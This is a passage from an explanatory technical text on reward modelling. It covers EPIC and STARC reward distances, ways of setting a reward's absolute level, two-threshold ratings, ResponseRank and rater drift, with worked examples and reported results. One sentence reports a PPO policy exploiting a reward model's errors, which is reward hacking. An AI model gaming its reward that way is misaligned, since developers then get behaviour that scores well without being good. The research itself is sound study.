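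Rewards for a sequence of steps need more than this, because potential shaping can change each step's reward differently. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)].

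The average runs over independent random states S and S′ and a random action A. For example, suppose a robot can end each step in room A or room B, with γ = 0.9, and earns 1 whenever it ends a step in room B. A shaped version of this reward gives room A a potential of 0 and room B a potential of 10.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
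| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 5 for steps from room A, −5 for steps from room B and 0 overall. The canonical reward for going from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. Correlation doesn't depend on the unit of reward, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change the distance either. The original and shaped rewards for the two rooms have a distance of 0, but applying the same formula without converting them to canonical form gives 0.38.

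Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC, a distance between reward functions, in a simulated maze. A reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.069 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it had a return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

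The result depends on which steps are used to compute the correlation. The researchers designed a reward function that was correct except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on steps from a random policy, which rarely reached that spot, but 0.40 on steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

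Another difficulty is that averaging over independent random states can include steps that no trajectory contains, such as a jump in the corridor from the start straight to the door. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore relies on learned rewards outside their training data, where they may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers the related problem of data that contain few of the possible steps.

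Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's real transitions instead. A STARC distance has three steps: convert both reward functions to a canonical form, divide each by its size, and measure how far apart they are. One suitable canonical form is

c(s, a, s′) = E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy under r, and the average runs over the next states S′ that the action can produce. In the example with two rooms, a policy that chooses rooms at random gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC. Unlike EPIC, this form also ignores reward that has merely moved between an action's possible outcomes.

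Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits how much true return a learner can lose, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, by switching to a policy with a higher return under the other reward function. If the distance is large, at least one such switch causes a large loss. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, this kind of loss had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. Estimates from samples can still be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates put the four test functions in the expected order.

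### Where a level can come from

These distances discard the reward's absolute level. An absolute threshold depends on that level, so the developer has to set it using further information or a convention. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Extra information | What it determines | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An option of known value | The level of every return that comparisons link to it | Raters judge the option according to that value |
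| Absolute ratings | The level, and the unit if the scale has two fixed points | Ratings mean the same thing for every prompt |
| Comparisons across prompts | How the levels of different prompts compare | People can compare answers to different questions |
| Demonstrations set to zero | A level by convention | Demonstrations are equally good on every prompt |
| Response times | The relative sizes of return differences | Faster choices reflect stronger preferences |
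| Answers of "equal" or "incomparable" | More about return differences, but no level | People use these answers as the model predicts |

The most direct way to set the absolute level is to compare against an option of known value, such as a finished episode with a reward of 0 per step. If the raters' noise level were unknown, a second option with a different known value would also determine the scale.

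Ratings of single answers can set the reward's level without an answer whose value is already known. Suppose people mark each answer as good or not good, and the probability of "good" is σ(r), where r is the answer's score. A score of 1 then means that 73.1% of raters call the answer good, and a score of 0 means that half do. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a text is toxic, can be combined in an ensemble without adjustment. If raters also compare the answers to each prompt, the rating probability of one answer per prompt is enough to set the level for all of them.

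Comparing answers to different prompts can link the answers across all prompts, leaving a single unknown constant. But raters may not know how to interpret such a comparison. They may prefer a medical answer to a recipe simply because they think the medical question matters more.

A developer can use demonstrations to set a zero for each prompt by subtracting the score of a human-written answer from all the scores for that prompt. A score of 0 then means "as good as the human's answer". But a careful human answer to an easy question and a hurried human answer to a hard one would both score 0. The reward model also needs to have learned how raters compare the human's answer with the others.

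Allowing raters to answer "equal" gives them a way to report small differences, but the answer still depends only on the difference. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answers, the model that Drago and colleagues use becomes Davidson's 1970 model of ties. The probabilities of "first is better", "second is better" and "equal" are proportional to

exp(Δ/2), exp(−Δ/2) and ν,

where Δ is the return difference and ν measures how readily the rater calls two options equal. For the direct walk against the walk with one wait, and ν = 1, the probabilities are 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307.

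The answer "incomparable" gives information about conflicts between objectives, but again only through return differences. Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons, the four answers determine the sum of the objectives' returns for every trajectory, including its absolute level. However, the level comes from their assumption that each return is a weighted sum of features with no constant term, so a trajectory whose features are all zero has a return of zero.

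### Two thresholds for every answer

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use coarse ratings to identify both a level and a scale. They start from a version of Thurstone's model in which people disagree more about some answers than others. The value of an answer varies from one judgment to the next and follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that the first of two answers wins is

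Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ here stands for the cumulative normal distribution.

Their first proposition is that comparisons cannot determine r and s. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. If raters compare only answers to the same prompt, both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

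The remedy is to ask whether each answer's value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which sorts answers into something like bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal scale. Since z = (r − τ)/s for each threshold, there are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

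s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If an answer passes the low threshold 84.1% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If a second answer passes the same thresholds 97.7% and 50% of the time, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 1 instead of 2. Compared with each other, each would win half the time. Against a third answer with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first would win 67% of the time and the second 76%, because greater disagreement about the first brings its results closer to an even split.

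The second proposition is that two thresholds always identify r and s in this way. The proof uses only the threshold labels, so comparisons aren't necessary, though they can make the estimates more precise. The result assumes that values are normally distributed and that the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt.

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known means and standard deviations, using 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds. The two-threshold model recovered both quantities better than the same model without thresholds. It was still clearly better when they changed 40% of the threshold labels at random.

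They then trained language models on four datasets in which annotators, or in one case reward models, had often disagreed. These datasets had no threshold labels, so they obtained scores from the Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, for models with 3 billion parameters trained on two of the datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of the scoring model by itself.

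| Method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Label source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, shares of votes | 71.7% | 79.4% | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 77.7% | – |
| Normal model, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% | – |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

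The threshold labels clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from copying a better judge. That explanation fits the Flash result on HelpSteer3 less well, because the trained model outperformed the judge. The gains also didn't extend to every test. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's vote shares scored 59.3%, and the model with thresholds from Flash scored 58.2%.

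The two-threshold models also chose better answers in best-of-n selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts. They worked best with answers ranked by a low percentile of their estimated values, which penalises answers that people disagree about. In PPO training, the two-threshold models remained stable, while the normal model without thresholds deteriorated quickly as the policy exploited its errors.

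None of these tests on language models requires an absolute level. The benchmarks and best-of-n selection depend only on how answers to the same prompt compare, and adding a constant to all scores for a prompt does not change PPO's average update. The experiments therefore show that threshold labels can improve a reward model, but not that its scores would be reliable for accepting or rejecting answers. If the reward model that supplies the labels learned only from comparisons within prompts, its own scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. That constant also affects the threshold labels, so scores learned from them may be unreliable for this purpose.

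### Learning how strong a preference is

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn the size of return differences, not the absolute level of returns. People often choose faster when one option is much better, but some people are faster overall, so the method ranks each person's choices separately, from fastest to slowest, with indifference at the bottom.

Suppose a rater makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model currently estimates return differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 in favour of the chosen options. The model gives this ranking a probability of

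e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^1.0/(e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.16.

The 1 in each denominator represents indifference, since e⁰ = 1. Training adjusts the returns to make the observed rankings more probable. With only one choice in the ranking, the formula becomes the usual Bradley–Terry probability.

On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Pooling raters of different speeds into a single ranking removed most of this advantage.

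Ranking by real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, which contains choices by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because workers also had to rate and justify their choices. Ranking by whether workers said one answer was slightly or clearly better raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by how many of four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. With this agreement ranking, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model's score.

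Other experiments used simulated returns as the signal of strength, on three simulated robots and a driving task. Policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Raters with different or changing standards

One objection to absolute ratings is that people have different standards, and one person's standards may drift over time. Comparisons partly avoid this problem. If a strict rater takes 0.5 off every answer, the 0.5 cancels when that rater compares two answers. The absolute level of the reward cancels in the same way, so the learner cannot recover it from comparisons.

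The effect of raters' strictness depends on which answers each rater judges. In the earlier example, the answer had mean 1 and standard deviation 2. If strictness varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the developer assigns raters at random, the two-threshold formula still gives a mean of 1, but the standard deviation rises to √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. This larger figure includes differences in strictness as well as disagreement about the answer. If stricter raters judge all the medical answers and take off 0.5, the means of those answers are 0.5 too low compared with recipes. Drift in strictness has a similar effect if raters judge recipes in January and medical answers in June.

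There is little evidence on how large these effects are. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, which supports the objection but doesn't measure drift. Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues show that ignoring differences between people can remove most of the benefit of response times, but the researchers chose the size of those differences. Fang and colleagues ran a test with 40% of labels changed at random, which doesn't cover errors that shift a whole topic in one direction. Their main experiments used automated judges, which don't tire but can still be biased.

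A developer can check for drift by repeating some answers in every batch of ratings. If the average rating of these answers falls by 0.5 between January and June, the raters have probably become stricter, and the developer can add 0.5 to the June ratings. This correction assumes that standards have changed equally for every topic, which the developer can test by including repeated answers from each topic.
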